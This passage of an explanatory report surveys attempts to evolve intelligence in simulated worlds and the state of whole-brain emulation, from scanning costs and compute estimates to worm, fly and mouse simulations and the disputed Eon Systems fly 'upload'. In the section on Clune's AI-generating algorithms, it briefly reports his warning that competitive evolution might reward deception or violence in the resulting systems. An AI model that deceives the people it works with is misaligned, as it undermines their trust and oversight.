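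Kumar and colleagues next evolved each new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds. Over time the warriors did better against human-written programs they had never faced. They also changed less from round to round, and warriors from 96 separate runs came to behave more alike, although their code stayed different. This convergence is useful for producing robust warriors, but it is the opposite of endless novelty. Part of the slowdown came from the method itself, because each added champion changes the growing pool of opponents less.

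Other projects fill their worlds with language-model agents from the start. *OpenLife* (2026) reports that such agents rewrote their own identities, adapted to a hostile environment and developed social behaviour. *TerraLingua* likewise lets agents develop their own activities without set objectives. We could learn a lot about societies of AI systems from experiments like these, but they are poor evidence that intelligence can evolve from scratch, because the agents had learned from human writing before the simulation began.

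### Why does the novelty run out?

One explanation for why progress stops is that the worlds are too simple and their inhabitants run out of problems. There is fairly good evidence for this. Hide-and-seek agents went through fewer stages of strategy when Baker and colleagues reduced the random variation between games, and POET's changing courses led to skills that direct training did not find. But these experiments show only that progress lasts longer in richer worlds, and nobody has shown that it can continue indefinitely in any simulated world.

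Weak rewards for intelligence are another likely cause, and Avida provides the clearest test. Longer programs take more time to copy, so added complexity must bring enough benefit to offset the delay. In the populations rewarded only for EQU, programs tended to become shorter and reproduce faster, much as Tierra's parasites had. *Genesis* (2026) introduces a platform for testing which features of a world keep evolution going without a fitness function. It calls this question untested, although the experiments with random programs had already covered part of it.

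The genetic encoding, or the language in which organisms are written, also matters. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues repeated their experiment with SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and saw no replicators after billions of executions. A hand-written replicator spread easily there, so the problem was finding one. The shortest they could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language, which is longer than the first replicators in the other languages. The experiment tests how encodings affect the origin of replication, but it provides little evidence about whether a better encoding would keep evolution going later.

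Most random changes also break a program. Kumar and colleagues argue that a language model's knowledge can speed up such searches by orders of magnitude, though they did not compare their method with random mutation. To maintain diversity, the method normally kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, and results got worse when it kept only one warrior overall.

The evidence is mixed on whether more computing power helps. Hide-and-seek training failed to converge when each update used 16,000 short stretches of play or fewer, but worked with 32,000 or more. In Avida, testing more variants did not help when the simpler functions went unrewarded. Extra computation seems to achieve little unless a world already offers a path of achievable steps.

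All of these experiments were tiny by today's standards. Even if each of POET's processor cores performed 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a generous estimate, a run would have used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is roughly a five-millionth of a frontier training run, and estimates for natural evolution are vastly higher. We therefore can't rule out that a well-designed world would go much further with more computation.

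### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, one of POET's developers, has made the most detailed case for building such a world. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed an AI-generating algorithm, which would start with something simple and produce general AI by itself. It would have to learn three things that people usually design:

- the structure of the neural network;
- the algorithm by which the network learns;
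- the environments in which it trains.

Clune gave several reasons to expect this to work. People would not have to invent and combine dozens of separate building blocks. Like Sutton, Clune expected learned methods to overtake hand-designed ones as computing power grew. Like Moravec, Clune treated natural evolution as proof that the goal is achievable. But Clune rejected the label "evolutionary approach" because other optimisation methods could do the searching.

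Designing the right world may be as hard as designing a mind. Clune partly accepts this objection, because if an algorithm learns how to learn, researchers have to design its training environments instead. The proposed solution is to generate the environments automatically as well. But this requires some way to identify which environments are worth keeping, and Clune calls that a wide-open question.

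Rewarding intelligence directly would not work at the start. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who point out that giving IQ tests to bacteria would not identify the most promising ones because they would all fail completely. Clune tentatively suggests keeping environments where earlier experience speeds up learning but there is more to learn. This rule is sensible, but an endless series of slightly different mazes might satisfy it. Clune acknowledges that researchers would also need to keep the environments relevant to the real world.

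The objection is therefore still strong. A general rule for choosing good problems might well be much simpler than a complete design for a mind, but nobody has found one that works beyond narrow domains. Clune also warns that the approach could be unusually dangerous, because competition might reward deception or violence, and a system might improve very suddenly once the right components were combined.

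Clune thought AI-generating algorithms would probably reach general AI before the hand-designed approach did, though he was highly uncertain. Developments since 2019 make that look less likely. He had assumed that the hand-designed approach might need hundreds of building blocks, though he allowed that a few might be enough. Today's leading models are much closer to needing only a few. They combine a fairly small set of methods with enormous amounts of human writing, which provides a ready-made range of problems, from children's stories to research mathematics.

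### How far are evolved systems from general intelligence?

The programs and players produced in simulated worlds so far are extremely far from superintelligence. Avida's greatest success was evolving a logic function that a computer science student can learn in a few minutes. Baker and colleagues gave their hide-and-seek players five new tests in the same simulated physics, including counting hidden boxes and building a shelter. The players' experience helped only slightly, on three of the tests. The best warriors in Core War are more sophisticated, and one beat 80% of its human-written opponents, but a language model supplied the programming knowledge.

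Results improve with scale up to a point, since the later stages of hide-and-seek appeared only after hundreds of millions of games. But none of these experiments has shown abilities rising steadily over many orders of magnitude of computation, as they have in language models, so there is little basis yet for predicting what a much larger simulated world would produce.

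## What would it take to run a human brain on a computer?

Brain emulation would copy the intelligence that evolution produced instead of searching for a new one. Engineers would preserve a human brain, map it in microscopic detail and build a software model that works the same way. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap for doing this, based on a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the progress since then.

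### Emulation and simulation

A brain simulation is any computer model of brain activity, however simplified. A whole-brain emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal causes and effects, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

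An emulation doesn't have to do exactly what the original brain would have done. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences grow until two copies act differently, and real brains are full of random noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that it does something the original might have done.

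An emulation could reproduce a typical human brain or a particular person's. A generic emulation would have the full range of human behaviour and learning ability, while an individual one would also keep most of one person's memories and skills. A generic emulation would be enough for a route to superintelligence. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects the first emulations to be generic because researchers will have to combine data from many brains.

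### The steps in the roadmap

The roadmap comes down to four steps:

1. Preserve a brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place, cut it into pieces thin enough to handle, and image every piece.
2. Trace each neuron through the images and find its synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other.
3. Work out what type each cell is, how strong each synapse is and how each part responds to signals, and turn this into equations.
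4. Run the equations on a computer, connected to a simulated body and surroundings.

Every known way of imaging a whole brain in enough detail destroys it, so researchers could not go back for information they had missed.

Engineers could do all this without a theory of intelligence, but they would need to know which details matter and what normal brain activity looks like, so they could tell when a model had gone wrong.

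It is unclear how realistic the simulated body must be. Brains deteriorate without sensation and movement, people's skills are tuned to their own limbs, and hormones constantly affect mood. But people can lose limbs or have a damaged inner ear replaced with an implant and remain themselves, so a fairly simple virtual body might be enough if the emulation can adapt to it.

### How much detail does the copy need?

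The roadmap depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. At some level between atoms and the whole brain, the smaller details must matter only in ways that simpler rules can capture. Computers have this property, since you can emulate one by tracking its ones and zeros and ignoring the electric currents, but turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep changing the large ones. If brains turned out to be like turbulent fluids in this way, whole-brain emulation would be infeasible.

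Sandberg and Bostrom describe 11 possible levels of detail. The two coarsest treat the brain as a set of modules or regions, and the two finest track individual molecules or quantum effects. The table shows the seven in between, with Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time at each level.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
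| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | The states of groups of proteins that work together | 10²⁷ |
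| 9 | The positions of those groups within the cell | 10³⁰ |

In an informal poll, the workshop's participants mostly settled on levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need parts of level 8 or 9. Levels 4 to 6 alone span a ten-million-fold range in computing power. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements radically uncertain.

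### Scanning 86 billion neurons

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion synapses in roughly 1,200 cubic centimetres. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, less than a thousandth of the width of a hair. To follow them and recognise synapses, researchers generally divide the tissue into cubes, called voxels, that are 10 to 20 nanometres wide. At 10 nanometres, a human brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels.

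Electron microscopes have produced nearly all the detailed wiring maps so far. The fastest use 91 beams at once and average up to 200 million voxels a second, including stoppages. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of them would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 instrument-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 instrument-years. They also cite a reasonably close estimate of 300,000 instrument-years, or 30,000 microscopes running for a decade. Using 15-nanometre voxels would cut the 190,000 instrument-years to about 57,000.

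These microscopes cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, plus about as much again for a few years of maintenance. If each lasted four years, a scan at 10 nanometres would take 48,000 of them and cost between about $50 billion and $1 trillion. At today's running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, the same work would cost at least $1.7 trillion. A factory-scale operation would presumably be much cheaper per hour, but any figure near $100 billion already assumes large savings.

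Expansion microscopy might be far cheaper. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches it evenly, so that a light microscope can show details that would otherwise be too small. One method, LICONN, expands tissue about 16-fold in each direction, which would enlarge a whole human brain to about five cubic metres. Researchers have used it to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that pace, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain.

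However, the LICONN team used a standard microscope. A design called ExA-SPIM collects voxels 56 times as quickly, though so far at too low a resolution to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine LICONN with ExA-SPIM, imaging a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. ExA-SPIM systems cost up to $250,000 each, so $4 billion would buy enough of them to finish in a year.

Nobody has built that combination, and the 56-fold speedup may not hold in continuous operation. Electron microscopes, for example, reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, 18 times their best long-run average. The $4 billion also leaves out the work of cutting, swelling and staining more than a million cubic millimetres of tissue.

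Data storage looks more manageable. At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up 2.4 zettabytes, or about 15% of the world's digital storage capacity in 2025. But a recent compression method shrinks such images up to 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, which could reduce the total to about 19 exabytes. Large commercial data centres can already hold several exabytes.

### Tracing the wiring

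Software now does most of the tracing, but even rare mistakes can ruin a map. A nerve fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart, and the software can lose it in any of them. It may split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one, and people then have to find and correct the errors. Expert proofreaders working on a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, proofreading a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people.

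PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, increased proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images. At that speed, proofreading would still take nearly two million person-years. Further automation could plausibly remove most of that work, given how quickly AI is improving at other visual and technical tasks.

Another approach is to give every neuron a label. Viruses carry genes into the brain that make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which works like a barcode and lets software match two fragments of the same neuron across a gap. In mice, a version with 18 proteins made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. Human donors would need the treatment before death, because only living neurons can make the proteins. One of the better viruses for delivery through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

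The full cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the project's findings, projects a cost of around $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion. Schons, who led the project, puts the cost of the first human map at about $100 billion and calculates that a $1 billion map would require a cost of one cent per neuron.

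The past trend only partly supports this projection. Costs fell 165-fold in almost 40 years, and reaching $1 by 2030 would take another hundredfold drop in about five. At the historical pace, getting from $100 to one cent would take about 70 years. The figures also come from small animals with simple neurons, whereas proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. The projection depends on AI soon making proofreading almost free. Researchers who work on tracing methods think this is likely, but it would not make the physical scanning any cheaper.

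### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

A complete wiring diagram would show which neurons connect but not exactly how they affect each other. That depends on which chemicals a synapse releases, which receptors detect them and which ion channels the receiving cell has, and electron microscopes show very little of this. Researchers can infer some of it. For example, they found in 2021 that larger synapses in mouse cortex are reliably stronger. Other signals bypass synapses. These include hundreds of neuropeptides, which can change a neuron's behaviour for much longer than an ordinary signal does.

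Scientists understand fast signalling best. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how charged atoms flowing through a neuron's membrane produce an electrical pulse, or spike. Detailed models still use their equations. A much simpler model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up incoming signals as charge, which gradually leaks away, and fires when the charge passes a threshold.

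The difficulty is choosing the right numbers for the equations. Many different combinations produce the same activity, so researchers can't identify the correct one just by watching a brain. They often have to stimulate one neuron and measure the effect on another.

Nobody can record the activity of every neuron in a human brain. Light scatters in tissue, so even in mice, microscopes can follow individual neurons only to a depth of about a millimetre. Electrodes go deeper but damage the tissue and reach few cells. Zanichelli and colleagues think such a complete recording will probably never be possible.

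Engineers would therefore have to predict how human neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. The proposed solution is to record neural activity in individual worms, fish larvae and flies, then map the neurons of those same animals, to learn how a neuron's visible features relate to its behaviour. Researchers could then apply these findings to human scans. Much depends on how well the findings carry over from such small brains to human ones, which is still unknown.

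### Learning and memory

A brain also changes as it works. Synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after heavy use. Over minutes to hours, they change in longer-lasting ways that probably underlie memory. Over days to weeks, neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity.

Both models that Zanichelli and colleagues use for their computing estimates leave out long-term plasticity, so neither could form new memories. An emulation like that might hold a short conversation, but it couldn't learn a new job or carry out a research project. It wouldn't even count as a generic emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, which requires a human capacity to learn.

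Researchers have some rules for how synapses change. Under the best known, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving neuron, and weaker if it fires just after. This matches some laboratory experiments, but the simple version fails when neurons fire in bursts or at different frequencies.

To find better rules, researchers would ideally watch the same synapse for days, recording every signal it received and the molecules inside it. The methods that show enough detail work only on dead tissue, so they show each synapse at only one moment. Researchers could instead grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them and preserve them at different times. But those neurons take months to mature and may not behave like neurons in a brain.

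Nobody knows how many such measurements would be enough. At $100 each, a million would cost $100 million, a small part of any scanning budget, but a hundred million would cost $10 billion, more than the microscopes in the cheapest scanning plan.

Small errors in the rules for plasticity could matter a lot. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines can stop people forming new memories while they can still talk, and lack of sleep also impairs memory. Fast signalling seems sturdier, since people who lose much of their brain tissue can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules might therefore seem normal at first and gradually become confused or change personality, so its developers might have to run it for months to discover the error.

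### Matching the brain and copying it

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously, partly because they answer different questions. In the 1990s Hans Moravec compared the retina with programs that detect edges and motion. Matching the retina took about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. The Open Philanthropy report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) considered four methods of estimation and drew on consultations with more than 30 experts. It concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does.

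Both figures are for matching the brain's abilities with any software that can do so. An emulation has to reproduce what the brain's parts do, even when that doesn't contribute to those abilities. Similarly, a few lines of code can do what a pocket calculator does, but modelling the voltage in each of its transistors would take far more computation.

In the more detailed of Zanichelli and colleagues' two models, every neuron has five compartments, each with its own Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and synapses weaken with use and then recover. The computer updates everything 10,000 times a second. A synapse takes about eight operations per update, or 80,000 FLOP/s, so 170 trillion synapses take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the neurons add about 2%.

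That is 14,000 times Carlsmith's figure but about 1/700 of the roadmap's estimate for level 5. The small number of compartments probably explains much of the gap, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that a highly detailed model could need hundreds per neuron. The number of synapses is also uncertain and could be several times higher.

AI chips would run brain models well below their headline speeds. An H100 reaches 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second only on its circuits for multiplying large blocks of numbers, and a brain model can hardly use those circuits. Its general-purpose circuits perform about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. At that rate, the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents could do the arithmetic for about 240 of the five-compartment brains, but not for a single brain at the roadmap's level 5.

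### Why memory may run out first

The computer also has to store the state of every synapse and fetch it for each update. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Engineers call this growing gap the memory wall.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and can move about 3 terabytes a second in or out of it. If each synapse needs 16 bytes, the whole model takes up 2.7 petabytes. The table shows how many H100s each part of the work would need. In the middle column, the computer updates every synapse at every step. In the right-hand column, it updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, which happens once a second on average.

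| Task | Update every synapse at every step | Update when a signal arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the arithmetic | 210,000 | 5,000 |
| Moving data in and out of memory | 9 million | 12,000 to 36,000 |
| Holding the model in memory | 34,000 | 34,000 |

Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives, known as event-driven simulation, saves so much arithmetic because most synapses are idle most of the time. But idle synapses still take up memory, so although the arithmetic would need only 5,000 chips, another 29,000 would be needed mainly for storage. If signals arrived several times a second, the tightest limit would be moving data to and from memory, rather than storage or arithmetic.

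Modeling long-term plasticity would require extra numbers for each synapse and might double the storage. Using less precise numbers would reduce it, as would leaving out the weakest synapses, though nobody has shown that a brain model would still work properly without those synapses. Running one brain in real time would plausibly take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. Schons estimates that a human brain model needs 1 to 3 petabytes, which implies nearly the same range.

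At least one existing machine, the American supercomputer El Capitan, is big enough in theory. It has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about five times what the event-driven version needs. In practice, communication between chips might slow the emulation down badly. In 2024, a much cruder simulation of 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips ran at least 65 times slower than real time, mainly because the chips were waiting for each other's messages.

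### The shortage of data

Existing computers could therefore probably run a moderately detailed model of a human brain, at least slowly, if anyone knew what numbers to put in it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* concludes that the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms. The clearest example is the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. A single chip from the 1980s could run a simple model of 2,000 neurons, and researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet built a faithful emulation. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes.

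The field is also very small, so some of the shortage may reflect a lack of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Schons thinks about $100 million could pay for a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, and that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions, though possibly ten times more. Schons puts the human map alone at $100 billion at today's equipment prices, so the tens-of-billions figure depends on technology becoming much cheaper.

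Better data might also show that emulation needs more chemical detail than most researchers now assume. Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might require hundreds of molecular markers instead of a few. Researchers can stain for about 20 proteins in one piece of tissue, a few at a time, and they have to image it again after each round. At four proteins per round, 200 markers would take 50 rounds and raise the imaging time from 16,000 microscope-years to 800,000. The LICONN team trained a model to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from structural images alone, so software could make some of this work unnecessary.

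Extra markers need not make the emulation harder to run if they only help engineers set the parameters of a simple model. But if the emulation had to track the chemistry itself, as at the roadmap's level 6, one brain would need about 3,000 times the general-purpose computing power of all the AI chips in the world.

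## How closely do today's brain simulations match real brains?

Nobody has emulated any animal's brain yet, not even a worm's. Researchers have built many simulations, with from about a hundred neurons to 86 billion. The smaller ones mostly match real brains more closely, because their builders had more measurements to work from.

### The worm

John White and colleagues spent years tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed images to make the 1986 wiring map of *C. elegans*, a nematode worm with 302 neurons. The map contains about 5,000 synapses between neurons, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. White's team combined images from several worms, but later maps of individual worms showed that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

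OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, tries to model the whole worm, from the ion channels in its neurons to the movement of its body. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that scientists had recorded from only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project estimated the rest from similar channels in other species. The simulated neurons drive the simulated muscles, but the body sends no signals back. The virtual worm can crawl, but it can't yet follow a smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn.

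BAAIWorm, a Chinese project from 2024, added that missing feedback. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. But the team could check only five of its neuron models against electrical recordings, and assigned values to the others by grouping them with similar neurons.

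The team then adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of simulated neurons was about as correlated as in real worms. The correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, were still typically off by about 0.28. This match is weak evidence that the underlying mechanisms are right, because the team had tuned the model to produce it.

No simulation yet reproduces the worm faithfully, mainly because the wiring map leaves out much of what the neurons do. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the routes the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. The worm's genes code for more than 300 neuropeptides, and no simulation includes them. Most of its neurons also seem to communicate through gradual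 changes in voltage, so modellers can't rely on the simple rules that work for spiking neurons.

Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modeling the biology. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Based on how quickly predictions improved with more data, the team estimated that predicting two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A well-funded institute could probably record that many, since worms are cheap to keep. The existing data come from many laboratories that used different methods, and no single laboratory has all the necessary expertise.

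### The larval zebrafish

A young zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, so researchers can watch activity in most of it. The main simulations cover single circuits because researchers had no complete wiring map when they built them.

One team mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one fish and turned the map into a very simple model of how the brain holds the eyes still. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. Another simulation, simZFish, reproduces the reflex that keeps a fish in place when its surroundings seem to drift. Its builders also put the model in a swimming robot, which held its position in moving water guided only by its cameras. But they had designed the circuit from recordings of that same reflex, so it wouldn't work for hunting or learning.

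### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project completed a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used the map to simulate nearly the whole brain in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the map. They set each neuron to excite or inhibit the neurons it connects to according to the chemical it releases, which software had predicted from images of the brain.

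Almost everything else in the model is an assumption. Every neuron follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule and stays silent until something stimulates it. The model has no gap junctions, neuropeptides, hunger or learning. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse. They chose it so that a certain level of activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would produce a strong response in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube.

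This simple model made surprisingly good predictions. For example, it predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attracted flies to low levels of salt, would suppress feeding. Shiu and colleagues activated these neurons in real flies and confirmed that they suppressed feeding. The exact wiring mattered too. With the real connections, sugar signals activated MN9 in every run, but when the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated it in only one run out of 100.

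#### What the accuracy figure measures

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions from their model of the fly brain with experiments, and 91% were correct. These were mostly yes-or-no predictions about particular neurons in feeding and grooming, such as whether activating a neuron would make the fly extend its feeding tube. The figure does not measure how much of a fly's brain activity or behaviour the model reproduces.

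Most of the predictions came from one experiment on 106 types of neuron. The model predicted that 11 types would trigger the feeding movement, and 10 of them did. It missed four others that also did. That makes 101 correct answers out of 106, or 95%, which is probably the source of the claim in Eon Systems' later announcement, quoted by Human Progress, that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". But 92 of the 106 types had no effect, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model's accuracy on the predictions outside this experiment was 84%.

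The model failed where its assumptions were most unrealistic. Inhibiting a neuron that is already silent does nothing, so the model missed at least one neuron that probably works by releasing others from inhibition. It also missed a neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the 127,400 simulated neurons and left the rest silent, whereas a living brain always has more activity than that.

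#### The maps of 2026

The 2024 map covered only the fly's brain. Two maps published in 2026 also include the ventral nerve cord, which does much the same job as a spinal cord.

The first comes from a female fly and has about 160,000 neurons. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, the *Nature* paper describing it, reports that 155 people spent a total of 38.6 working years correcting the software's mistakes. Even so, only 18% of the detected synapses have an identified neuron on both sides. The researchers also calculated about 24 billion scores for how strongly each neuron might influence every other. The scores don't distinguish excitation from inhibition, and the researchers warn that they are no substitute for experiments.

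The second map comes from a male fly and has 166,691 neurons. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published it in *Cell* in September as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026), two Google researchers who worked on the map, report 125 million connections and call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. With complete maps of both sexes, researchers can start to measure how much wiring varies between flies, which matters for copying a particular fly.

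The female map also suggests that a model of the brain alone leaves out much of what controls the body. The strongest influences on the neurons that drive muscles and organs mostly come from sensors in the same part of the body, through short local loops. Brain regions for learning and navigation regulate these loops, but the fly can perform some actions without those regions.

### Did Eon Systems upload a fruit fly?

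In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly in a sandpit. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae and starts to eat, while dots in the shape of a fly's brain flicker beside it. A couple of days later Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The posts got millions of views.

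Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (10 March 2026) describes the demonstration as a combination of parts that other researchers had mostly already published. The brain is the 2024 model by Shiu, who now works at Eon. A separate model of the fly's visual system supplies the activity in the visual neurons. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly.

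The brain and body take turns in a loop:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar on a leg or dust on an antenna, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands.
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

Most of the output neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A real fly has about 1,300 of them. Eon used a handful, including one for walking speed, two for steering and a few for grooming. A separate neuron, MN9, controlled feeding. The descending neurons switched on or adjusted controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, and these controllers determined how the legs moved. In a living fly, the nerve cord does that work with some 20,000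 neurons, none of which Eon's system simulates.

Eon was open about the limits of the system:

- The visual activity is "decorative" and hardly affects what the fly does.
- Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the fly always reacts to the same signal in the same way.
- The team chose by hand how strongly a neuron's activity should affect, say, the speed of a turn.
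- The few descending neurons cover only a small part of a fly's behaviour, and real ones work in large groups.
- The brain model can respond to an approaching threat, but the team had not yet connected that response to the body.
- Steps of 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

Eon also wrote that its results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does. This careful account contradicts the claim that made the video famous, but probably far fewer people have read it.

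Neuroscientists objected strongly to the word "uploaded". One of the most detailed critiques is *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes research on brain emulation. It argues that the body model hides the brain model's failures, because the controllers turn even badly timed signals into realistic steps. According to the foundation, output from a random generator or a different animal's brain could also look like fly behaviour. The virtual world was also so simple that the simulated fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

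The point about random signals is probably slightly overstated. With random signals, the simulated fly would walk convincingly but groom and eat at the wrong times, and the shuffling experiment suggests that the real wiring matters for connecting sugar to feeding. Still, a programmer could produce almost the same video with three rules: clean the antennae when they are dusty, eat when there is sugar, and otherwise walk towards the food. The video therefore can't show whether the simulated brain works like a fly's.

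Andregg replied in an interview with *The Verge* that uploading is a matter of degree. By that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body, and so were many older models that included some wiring from real brains. The demonstration is useful engineering, since anyone who wants to emulate an animal will have to connect a brain to a body, but it did not make the brain model more accurate.

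The release of the male map led to a second wave of excitement in September, with videos of fly brains playing *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault concluded that most of the demonstrations with public code had no complete loop from sensing to movement. The *Beat Saber* player made little use of visual input, and it had learned a single track and could not play others.

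### Mouse and rat brains

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain, published by the MICrONS consortium in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. Before mapping the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse was awake, so scientists can compare what a neuron does with how it connects to others. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the map's tracing of the outgoing fibres for only about 1,700 neurons.

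Simulations of larger areas have to fill in the wiring by other means. In 2020 researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They estimated the connections from many separate experiments and adjusted them until the neurons fired at realistic rates. Independent experiments later confirmed some of the model's predictions about the wiring. But other researchers found that the model's electrical currents did not match recordings, even though its firing rates were realistic. To correct this, they had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas.

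In 2025, scientists from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation was an impressive test of the computer and the software, but it could not be a copy of any mouse's cortex, because nobody has mapped a whole one at the level of synapses.

#### The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

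The most ambitious plans predate all of these maps. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 and said in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. When the project ended in 2024, its largest detailed model covered part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

The project had no wiring map to copy, so its software placed digital neurons of 60 types in the right proportions and connected them where their branches came close together. It then removed connections until the density of synapses roughly matched that of real tissue. The resulting activity resembled recordings from living rats, both at rest and when the researchers imitated the touch of a whisker. However, the model represents a part of the cortex that does not specialise in whiskers. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac also objected that this method produces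 wiring that is only statistically realistic. Such a model might be a good guide to rat cortex in general, but it would not contain anything that a particular rat had learned.

Markram helped to launch the Human Brain Project in 2013 with European Union funding. It was supposed to simulate a human brain within a decade and cost about €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists criticised its aims and management in an open letter the following year, and Markram soon lost control of it. Under new leaders, the project concentrated on brain atlases, databases and computing tools, which many researchers now use. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

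### Human-scale simulations

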